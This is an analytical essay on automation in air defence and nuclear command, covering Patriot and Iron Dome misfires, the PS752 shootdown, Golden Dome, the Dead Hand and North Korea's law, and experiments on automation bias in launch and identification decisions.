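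The crew had about a minute to decide. The British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

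The ministry describes the crew as launching the missile, so a person probably approved the shot. That person had little information beyond the software's classification. The argument about thousands of deaths didn't apply, because an anti-radiation missile threatens the battery, not a city. If such a missile would kill ten soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, the threshold for firing is about a 17% chance that the target is a missile, rather than 1%.

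Commanders then tried to add a human check by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to make their launchers ready.

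According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order removed the last obstacle to firing, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

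NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak confirmation because both used the same type of radar and could have suffered the same interference. A different type of sensor would have been a much better check, which is why early-warning crews compare satellite data with radar data.

Central Command found that soldiers had also violated launch procedures, although its public summary gave no detail. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings and decided against disciplinary action. An army board had recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that unfair, because the crews had done what the army had trained them to do.

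### A low error rate among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot mistakenly shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,000 sorties. Yet those two shots made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. When there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, mistaken shots will make up a noticeable share of the total even if the software is almost always right about aircraft. The same base-rate problem makes most missile warnings false.

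The board blamed poor IFF performance, weak data links between air-defence systems, and an operating method that was "largely automatic" and better suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that for 12 years the army had trained Patriot officers mainly to fight ballistic missiles, and that their skill at tracking aircraft had declined.

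Hawley is less confident that more human control would work. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then correcting it within a minute, and he thinks it unreasonable to rely on them to do it. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He warned the army about this in 1992. It later taught crews to question the software's classifications, but in 2017 he wrote that training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests.

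I find Hawley's diagnosis more convincing than the board's remedy, at least for ballistic missiles. After White's death, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. That rule would have prevented both accidents, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the coalition never learned what harm the rule would have done. A narrower rule could allow automatic fire only at fast ballistic tracks that a separate sensor has confirmed, and require a person to approve every shot at anything that might be an aircraft.

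### Iron Dome and the machine guns, 2018

Late on 25 March 2018, Iron Dome batteries in southern Israel launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, where Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters. Ahronheim reported that the batteries fired ten interceptors, worth half a million dollars, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, reported about twenty.

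Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, who commanded Israel's air defences, said the system had identified a ballistic threat to Zikim, a community near the border. Bullets follow ballistic paths, so predicting where they would land could not have shown that they weren't rockets. The army had also raised the system's sensitivity because it expected unrest in Gaza. Haimovitch denied any human or technical error, and in a narrow sense he was right, because the army had chosen to accept more false alarms to miss fewer rockets.

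Iron Dome did not fire entirely on its own that night. Haimovitch credited the battery commander with the decision, and The Jewish Press quoted him praising the troops as "brave, sharp and professional". But they had five seconds, which is enough time to approve or refuse a shot but not to telephone anyone or study the track. Somebody had made the main human decision earlier, when setting the system's sensitivity.

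The interceptors destroyed themselves after finding no target, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Iron Dome detected machine gun fire across the border, officials say*. About 40 minutes after the sirens, the army acknowledged that nobody had launched any rockets. The episode supports the argument about costs, because the false alarm wasted money and frightened people but the interceptors hurt nobody. Gross also mentions that people may take the next siren less seriously.

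Israeli tanks also shelled two Hamas positions. Ynetnews' *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* puts the first reports of the shelling about two hours after the alarm, though the tanks may have fired earlier. The army said it took all fire towards Israel seriously, and Gross suggests that it may have believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. If so, the interceptor launches were mistakes that did little harm, but people then made the same mistake when they retaliated.

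### Flight 752, Tehran, 2020

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, and it expected an American response. It had placed mobile launchers near the airport but left the airspace over Tehran open.

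The launcher was a Tor-M1, a short-range Russian system that carries its own radar and missiles on one vehicle. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) compares Iran's account with other evidence, including classified intelligence. Iran said that the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and that its direction system was then off by 105 degrees. Binnie (2020) noted that an earlier Iranian report had put the error at 107 degrees. With an error of that size, an airliner climbing away from the airport, which was southeast of the launcher, would have seemed to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq.

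| Tehran time | Seconds after misidentification | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:12 | n/a | Flight 752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | 0 | The operator takes it for an incoming cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | 23 | He tries to report it, but the coordination centre receives nothing |
| 06:14:39 | 43 | He fires without a reply |
| 06:14:56 | 60 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | 73 | He fires a second missile |
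| 06:18:23 | 267 | The aircraft crashes |

These times come mostly from Iran. A general in the Revolutionary Guard, which operated the launcher, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but according to Iran's timeline the operator had 43 seconds. The general may have been counting only the time after the failed call.

Iran's rules did not allow operators to fire if they had lost contact, according to Bernama. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator who shot down PS752 broke these rules, but thought Iran was using him to deflect attention from senior officials who had kept the airspace open. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) called Iran's explanation plausible but said Iran had supplied no evidence for it.

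### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

With automatic fire and no other change, the launcher would probably have made the same error, because its software would have used the same false direction. Four airliners left the airport between 5:00 and 5:39 a.m., after the launcher had moved. If its radar was on and they came within range, the operator let them pass, but software with a rule to fire at anything approaching from Iraq might have hit the first. Iran said the launcher was on standby until 6:07, which the Canadian team found hard to believe of a unit on high alert.

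Better classification could have helped, since the misalignment changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its speed or climb. A cruise missile near its target would not normally climb steadily like an airliner. But the Canadian team was unsure how precisely this Tor measured height. An IFF check might have failed too, because Russian systems of this kind may use a different radio band from civil aircraft. In 2003, Patriot's more sophisticated software misclassified a jet as a missile because there was no IFF reply and the criteria were loose.

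Automation would have been most useful before firing. The launcher could have compared its heading with a satellite compass, or its radar tracks with the positions that airliners broadcast, and warned the crew that its bearings were wrong by 105 degrees. These are simple calculations that do not require software to judge anyone's intentions. The coordination centre could have made the same comparison, which is partly why the Canadian team thought commanders should have noticed the error.

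A lock that blocked any launch without a code from the coordination centre could also have enforced the rule that the operator broke, and would probably have saved flight 752. However, an enemy could then disarm every launcher before an attack by jamming the radio link, so a military would be reluctant to use such a lock in wartime. Near an open civilian airport, the lock seems well worth that risk. Closing the airport would have been safer still and required no new equipment.

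### Friendly fire over Kuwait and the Red Sea

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data still listed the jets as friendly-fire losses that September.

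The evidence suggests that automatic air defences did not cause these losses. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Central Command would not comment on that. If the sources were right, a pilot fired, and the incident shows that people also misidentify aircraft during attacks by Iranian missiles, drones and aircraft.

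The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, hours after its strike group had begun attacking Houthi targets in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some of them systemic, and to the stress of an early Houthi counterattack. The incident weakens the assumption that a person in the loop will recognise a friendly aircraft, but it does not show that software would have done better.

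### Golden Dome and the first minutes of flight

In January 2025, Donald Trump ordered work on the American missile shield now called Golden Dome. His executive order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile during its boost phase, while its motors are still burning. The order did not specify whether a person would have to approve each shot. The Pentagon's 2026 request for threat-tracking software included a fully automatic mode, but that mode is for analysis, so it does not show that the interceptors will fire automatically.

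The short time available for an interception will create strong pressure to automate these defences. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a missile's motors burn for 180 seconds and that satellites need 45 seconds to detect it and establish a track. In the remaining 135 seconds, an interceptor averaging 5 kilometres a second could cover 675 kilometres if it left at once, but only 500 kilometres if a person took 35 seconds to approve the shot.

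To give a person those 35 seconds, the United States would need roughly 80% more interceptors in orbit for the same coverage, because coverage is proportional to the square of an interceptor's reach and (675 ÷ 500)² is about 1.8. The government would have to pay for human approval long before any crisis, and officials looking for savings might well remove the approval step.

Boost-phase interception also can't use the kind of impact prediction that lets Iron Dome hold fire. Until the motors stop, a small change in speed or direction can move the impact point by hundreds of kilometres, and a rocket bound for orbit may look much like a missile aimed at a city. Russian radar operators faced a similar uncertainty with the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, but they could wait for it to burn out, whereas a boost-phase interceptor has to hit its target before then.

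A mistaken shot could then be far more serious than a wasted Iron Dome interceptor. If software destroyed a Chinese space rocket or test missile, Beijing might reasonably see it as an American attack and wonder what would follow. A correct shot could also alarm a third state. North Korean missiles aimed at the continental United States would fly north over China or Russia's Far East, so American interceptors would fire their motors above or near those countries. Chinese and Russian warning satellites might detect the motors without showing what the interceptors were targeting.

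Destroying the booster might not destroy the warhead, which could fall short and land in a country that neither side meant to hit. Washington could explain this by hotline only after firing, because a boost-phase interceptor would have to launch before anyone could finish the call.

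## Automatic nuclear retaliation: Perimeter, North Korea's law and American proposals

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as the Dead Hand, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The United States has no such system, although two retired officers proposed one in 2019.

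The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it could prevent a mistaken launch, because leaders who are sure their country will retaliate do not need to act on a doubtful warning. This works only if the system waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly does, because a system that reacts to the warning itself would start a war over a false alarm.

### How Perimeter reportedly works

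Perimeter's command rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They fly over the country and send the launch order straight to the missile silos, so it can get through even if an attack has destroyed the headquarters in between. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia’s Scariest Doomsday Weapon* identifies the rockets as modified SS-17 intercontinental missiles.

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system and later wrote a book about nuclear command, so accounts of it agree partly because they share a source. West Hawaii Today (2012) credits him with perfecting a troubled, "partially automatic" design that entered service in 1985. Podvig cites his book for the main steps. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* notes that a well-known 2009 article in Wired magazine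 also drew on an interview with him.

| Step | What reportedly happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Leaders who fear an attack give a reserve command post conditional authority to launch | Yarynich's book |
| Explosion test | Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory | Yarynich's book; details of the sensors from interviews |
| Link test | The reserve post checks whether it has lost the leadership and the General Staff's command post | Yarynich's book |
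| Launch | A duty crew in a bunker launches the command rockets | Interviews; the crew's freedom to refuse is unknown |
| Transmission | The rockets send the launch order to the silos | Little disagreement |

Accounts differ slightly on the sensors. According to Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, the retired Soviet general Varfolomei Korobushin said in 1992 that a combination of "light, radioactivity, and overpressure" would trigger the system. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors in *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Either set would measure the physical effects of an explosion, which sunlight on a cloud can't produce.

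The main dispute about Perimeter is whether a person has to decide to launch. The New York Times reported in 1993 that, once switched on, the system would signal the rockets by itself if its sensors detected a nuclear attack on Moscow and it lost contact with top commanders. In 2009 the journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book about Perimeter, described three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide whether to launch. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* quotes both accounts.

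Podvig has better evidence because he cites Soviet documents. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which leaders would switch on during a "threatening period" after notifying the adversary. The idea had too little support among Soviet leaders, and the command system never operated that way. A person would still have had to assess the situation before ordering a launch.

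However, Podvig writes that the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown. If the three officers were ordered to launch whenever both tests were positive, and obeyed, they would have behaved much like a machine. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian missile general, has claimed that Perimeter still functions and that Russia has improved it, but Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by either claim.

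### What North Korea's law provides for

Under North Korea's law, the country must launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system, according to the translation quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* adds that the strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

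South Korea has announced plans of the kind this clause seems meant to deter. Under Kill Chain, it would strike North Korean missiles before launch if an attack looked imminent. Under Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, it would answer a nuclear attack by striking the North's leadership. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* reports that analysts think Pyongyang mainly wants to deter South Korea and the United States from "decapitation strikes", attacks meant to kill a country's leaders.

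Ankit Panda, a specialist on North Korea's nuclear forces, told Reuters that the word "automatically" may mean a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim Jong Un were dead, so it need not refer to a computer. South Korean intelligence did not specify whether any technical trigger was operational or forthcoming, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : comment l'assassinat de Khamenei a poussé Kim Jong-un dans ses retranchements* (2026).

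In May 2026 several outlets reported that North Korea had written an automatic nuclear strike into its constitution. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response*, for example, quoted a revised "Article 3" of the nuclear policy law as the new constitutional language. The quoted words nearly match the 2022 law. Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, shows that Article 3 of the constitution is about citizenship.

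The constitution's nuclear provision, Article 89, gives Kim command of the nuclear forces. It says he "may also delegate authority" to use them to a state nuclear command organisation, in the translation by ISW (2026), an American research group. When North Korea put the constitution back online in November, *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) listed four main changes, and an automatic strike was not among them. Reports that the constitution provides for automatic nuclear retaliation were therefore probably wrong, though the 2022 clause is real.

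Delegation makes Panda's reading more likely. ISW's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* describes this as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command, and suggests that Pyongyang wants its dispersed forces to stay usable. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, thinks an officer responsible for the response would now feel legally bound to carry it out. The law could make retaliation nearly automatic without any new equipment. In the 1970s, most of the Soviet command centres that received a false automatic alert ignored it, and North Korea's law seems designed to discourage that kind of independence.

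North Korea's trigger is also much looser than Perimeter's. It requires only that an attack put the command system "in danger", not that the system be lost or that a nuclear explosion occur. India's 2025 conventional strike on Nur Khan, close to the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces, would arguably have met that test. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* concludes that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation.

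### Would certain retaliation let leaders wait?

The argument for a dead hand is that an enemy could kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they could respond, but has no reason to try if it knows that retaliation will come anyway. Leaders who trust the system can then wait to find out whether a warning is real.

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026, which made decapitation look far more feasible. Lankov called this a "wake-up call" for Pyongyang. The same attack would be harder in North Korea because the country has few traffic cameras to hack, its internal network is tightly controlled, and Kim Jong Un often travels by armoured train. Attackers would also have to stop his officers from launching nuclear weapons. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* that the country has 60 to 100 of them. If a few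 officers could launch even some of these weapons, killing Kim would be extremely risky whether or not retaliation was automatic.

A dead hand can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. This is the joke in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which gave the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) its title. Perimeter entered service in 1985 but became an open secret only in 1993, so it can have done little to deter Washington before then. Even if Moscow had announced the system, Americans might not have believed it, since they were sceptical of Moscow's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

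Perimeter could give Soviet leaders a reason to wait even though it was secret, because they knew it existed. In Hoffman's account, a leader who could not tell whether missiles were coming could hand the decision to the officers in the bunker instead of launching at once. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the officers would have no reason to fire.

This is a strong argument, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to wait. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were expected to survive an attack, but those launchers were still expected to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who accepted those numbers did not have to save every missile. They worried about whether a launch order would reach the surviving launchers, and Perimeter was one of several backup channels for sending it.

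A dead hand makes a country safer only if it prevents more mistaken launches than it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders in a severe crisis have a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching on a false alarm, and that a dead hand cuts this to 1 in 5,000. It would prevent eight mistaken launches in 10,000 such crises, so it would be worth having only if it caused fewer than eight. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but nobody has enough experience of such crises to check whether a real system meets that goal.

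### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, an August 2019 article in War on the Rocks, the two retired officers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance.

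Despite its name, their system would be closer to automatic launch on warning than to Perimeter, because it would have to act before an incoming missile arrives and couldn't wait for an explosion. It would therefore lose the main safety advantage of a dead hand and depend on the same kind of warning equipment that produced the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Critics of nuclear automation, whose arguments Schwartz and Horowitz review, mostly worry that such a system would fail. Automated flight-control software contributed to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading software helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, before people could intervene. Unlike the market's losses, the destruction of a city could not be reversed. Hackers might also set off a nuclear system or disable it.

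A machine-learning system would also be hard to inspect and would have no real attacks to learn from. But simple rules can fail too. In June 1980 the Pentagon's display falsely showed that 220 missiles had already landed, so a rule that waited for impacts would have needed its own explosion sensors to avoid retaliating by mistake.

Submarines are the best reason to think the United States doesn't need an automatic retaliation system. The War Zone describes the Navy's Ohio-class submarines as the core of the country's ability to retaliate. An enemy that destroyed Washington and every missile silo would still face them, so a president can wait before ordering retaliation without relying on a machine.

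Submarines do not fully solve the problem, because somebody has to survive to give the order. Each British prime minister therefore writes sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. A commander can take hours to confirm that, but a missile crew under attack could not. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former American arms-control officials, raises the possibility that new sensors could make submarines easy to find, which would make them less reassuring. Its introduction claims that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated chain of command. North Korea has no submarine fleet comparable to either country's.

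### What the United States has and does not have

The United States has no system that automatically launches nuclear weapons when it detects an attack or when national leaders stop responding. It no longer has command rockets like Perimeter's. It also has no way to destroy a nuclear missile after launch, as Allen and Levin wrote in 2024. Its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop would rule out an automatic trigger.

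The War Zone explains a routine check on the Minuteman III force that has been confused with a dead hand. Every six hours, launch crews have to answer a prompt from the system. If a crew does not respond within ten minutes, its missiles start monitoring for a command from an airborne command post. The missiles still need a valid launch code, which somebody has to decide to send. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, added that crews in other launch centres can answer the prompt, and that a missed answer only leads to more inquiries.

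From 1963, the U.S. Air Force kept rockets much like Perimeter's, with radio transmitters that could broadcast launch codes over the missile fields if other communications failed. A person would still have had to decide to launch them. The Air Force retired the rockets after George H.W. Bush reduced the alert level of the nuclear forces in 1991.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

The dead hand has so far been a way to deter an attack, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a government could also use automation to support aggression. Russia might, for example, invade Estonia and threaten nuclear war if NATO intervened. NATO might doubt that Vladimir Putin would carry out a threat that could destroy Russia too, but a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless somebody had programmed it to take them into account. The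 economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken between two drivers, and automating the threat is like throwing out the steering wheel while the other driver watches.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three experiments in Britain, using an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants read that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders.

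| | First public sample | Second public sample | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | separate groups read each threat | the same, with less stark wording | each MP read both threats |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervened | up 12.3 percentage points | up | no significant effect, about 39% either way |
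| Effect on support for intervening | down; strong opposition was 20%, against 10.9% | down, but not significantly | down about 9 points |
| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental nuclear strike | up more than 13 points | up | no significant effect |

The results support the theory only in part. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the MPs, who nevertheless became less willing to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about what a machine would do, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference in the sample of 117 MPs amounts to ten or eleven people, so another sample could easily produce a smaller effect. In the first public sample, between 42% and 47% still supported intervention.

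The accident result doesn't fit the theory well, because a threat works by making obedience safer than defiance. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived danger of defying Putin by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived danger of an accident, even if NATO obeyed, by slightly more. By the participants' estimates, backing down therefore improved safety no more than it did when Putin controlled the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could still make a target give way. That would make most sense if the target expected Russia to switch the automated system off afterwards.

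The experiment also assumed that participants knew from their own intelligence agencies that the machine was on. In reality, Moscow would have to convince a sceptical NATO. It could stage a test or announce the machine publicly, but a leader could also announce a machine that did not exist. Schwartz and Horowitz expect even an uncertain claim to have some effect, but they leave testing this to future research.

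Their hypothetical system reacts to a detected launch, as Lowther and McGiffin's would. A government could not use the same trigger both to reassure itself and to frighten NATO away from Estonia. A system meant for reassurance should be slow and wait for explosions, but frightening NATO requires a response to the first missile or aircraft, which leaves the system vulnerable to every false alarm.

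### One accidental explosion

An accident could involve a nuclear explosion as well as a false alarm. A warhead might detonate in storage, on the road, or where a mistakenly launched missile landed. The table applies three possible triggers to such accidents and to some of the events described earlier, assuming that leaders had already activated the system.

| Event | Trigger: warning of a launch | Trigger: explosions and dead links | Trigger: attack endangers the command system |
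|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms of 1979 and 1983 | fires, unless it needs a second sensor | does not fire | fires only if officers believe the alarm |
| Conventional strike near a nuclear headquarters, as at Nur Khan | may fire | does not fire | probably fires |
| Accidental nuclear explosion far from the capital | does not fire, if no missile flew | does not fire while links work | fires only if officers blame an enemy |
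| Accidental nuclear explosion near the capital | does not fire, if no missile flew | may fire | probably fires |

The last row is the most dangerous for a system like Perimeter. It has two tests, and each is supposed to guard against a false alarm from the other, but an explosion near the capital could set off the sensors and destroy the communications at the same moment. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have left a single detonation unanswered, presumably treating it as an accident. A designer could build in the same restraint by requiring several explosions. But one well-placed warhead might be enough to kill the leadership, so a military that feared such a strike would be reluctant to require more than one.

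The designer of an automatic retaliation system would also have to decide whether disputed territory counts as the country's own. Perimeter reportedly looked for explosions on Soviet soil. Russia now claims Crimea and four other regions of Ukraine, so a Russian system that used the country's official borders could treat an explosion there as an attack on Russia. India and Pakistan would have the same problem in Kashmir, although neither is known to have such a system. North Korea's new constitution does not specify clear land or sea borders with the South.

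In Korea, the two sides' plans could also trigger each other. If a North Korean missile launched by accident exploded in the South, Seoul might mistake it for a deliberate nuclear attack and carry out its plan to punish the North by striking its leadership. That strike would meet the condition for automatic retaliation in Pyongyang's law. If the warhead exploded near Pyongyang instead, the surviving officers might be unable to reach Kim or to learn quickly whose weapon it was. The law requires them to strike immediately if an enemy is attacking, so an officer who waited to find out would risk disobeying it.

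## Experiments on launch decisions by people and language models

No leader has ever had to decide on nuclear retaliation with enemy missiles in the air, so researchers simulate the decision. They have had volunteers play the president in virtual reality, and in other experiments have given people a few seconds to identify an aircraft with a machine's advice. They have also had language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. These experiments show more about how people and models respond to advice, options and incentives than about how having less time affects their decisions.

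### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH) call their simulation The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries the American president's launch codes. A volunteer playing the president first takes the oath of office, Riles writes in a profile of Weiner. An alarm then sounds, and an officer leads the volunteer to a secure room where a clock counts down from 15 minutes, as D'Agostino describes in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (2022). When the time runs out, the incoming missiles will destroy America's land-based missiles. The president can choose among three retaliatory strikes, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's page *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

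Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with Weiner and Kütt, says the data were collected between September and December 2021. The volunteers were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Kütt told the Guardian's Julian Borger that the great majority chose one of the three strikes, according to ISPR's repost of Borger's article, *'15 minutes to save the world'*. In a summary on the Princeton programme's site, Weiner and Kütt conclude that the results cast doubt on whether a president facing an incoming strike would decide rationally.

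Borger, who tried the simulation, rejected all three options and had to devise his own under time pressure. He ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal, to begin only after the first missiles had landed and the attack was confirmed. His advisers suggested delegating launch authority to the vice president in case he was dead by then. This was a sensible way to handle an uncertain warning, and Soviet procedure in 1983 relied on much the same idea.

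The list of options may explain much of the result. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes experiments in which many people chose "no launch" when it was an explicit option. When it wasn't listed, most retaliated, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. The volunteers in The Nuclear Biscuit may therefore have been responding to the briefing as much as to the missiles. A real president might receive a similar briefing, which suggests that adding an explicit "no launch" option could prevent some launches.

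Students and policy professionals also know that no city will be destroyed, which could make them either more willing to launch or more comfortable waiting. The simulation's creators had a political purpose. They wanted to make people face what American nuclear strategy could lead to, according to a statement quoted in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, so they had a reason to make the choice harrowing.

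### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

A president in The Nuclear Biscuit has to take the warning more or less as it comes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a simpler task in which people could sometimes check a machine's advice. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. (Horowitz also co-wrote the experiments on automated nuclear threats described earlier.)

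Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had 10 or 7 seconds, less than the 30 to 45 seconds that a Pakistani official claimed for Nur Khan. Then an adviser, either an AI program or a human analyst, gave an answer, and participants could keep theirs or change it. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect, and in some rounds participants received none.

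When they received advice, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a quiz and questions about experience and familiarity. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answers 20% of the time, those with some background 25%, and those with the most 16%. The researchers compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who have learned enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet know where it fails.

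Knowledge of AI also seemed to help people choose which advice to take. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased. However, few participants were at the top of the knowledge scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

A changed answer doesn't necessarily show automation bias. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average participant got 2.65 out of 5 right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested. A better measure of bias would count only people who abandoned a correct answer because a machine gave them a wrong one.

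### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that count. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The paper compares them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which everyone could check the advice against the picture.

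| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, when the AI advice was wrong (adjusted for age, sex, skill and views of AI) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when the AI advice was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were much harder to mislead than the public group, even though more of their first answers were correct and could be changed to wrong ones. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public group. Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI may explain this, although their experiment cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered for a little course credit, and the public group had done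 the task three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI.

The last row of the table is probably weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, than Kahn and colleagues suggest. The row seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had no reason to change it. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and 45% of those rounds had AI advice, there would be about 1,580 rounds with advice in total, close to the 1,592 in the table.

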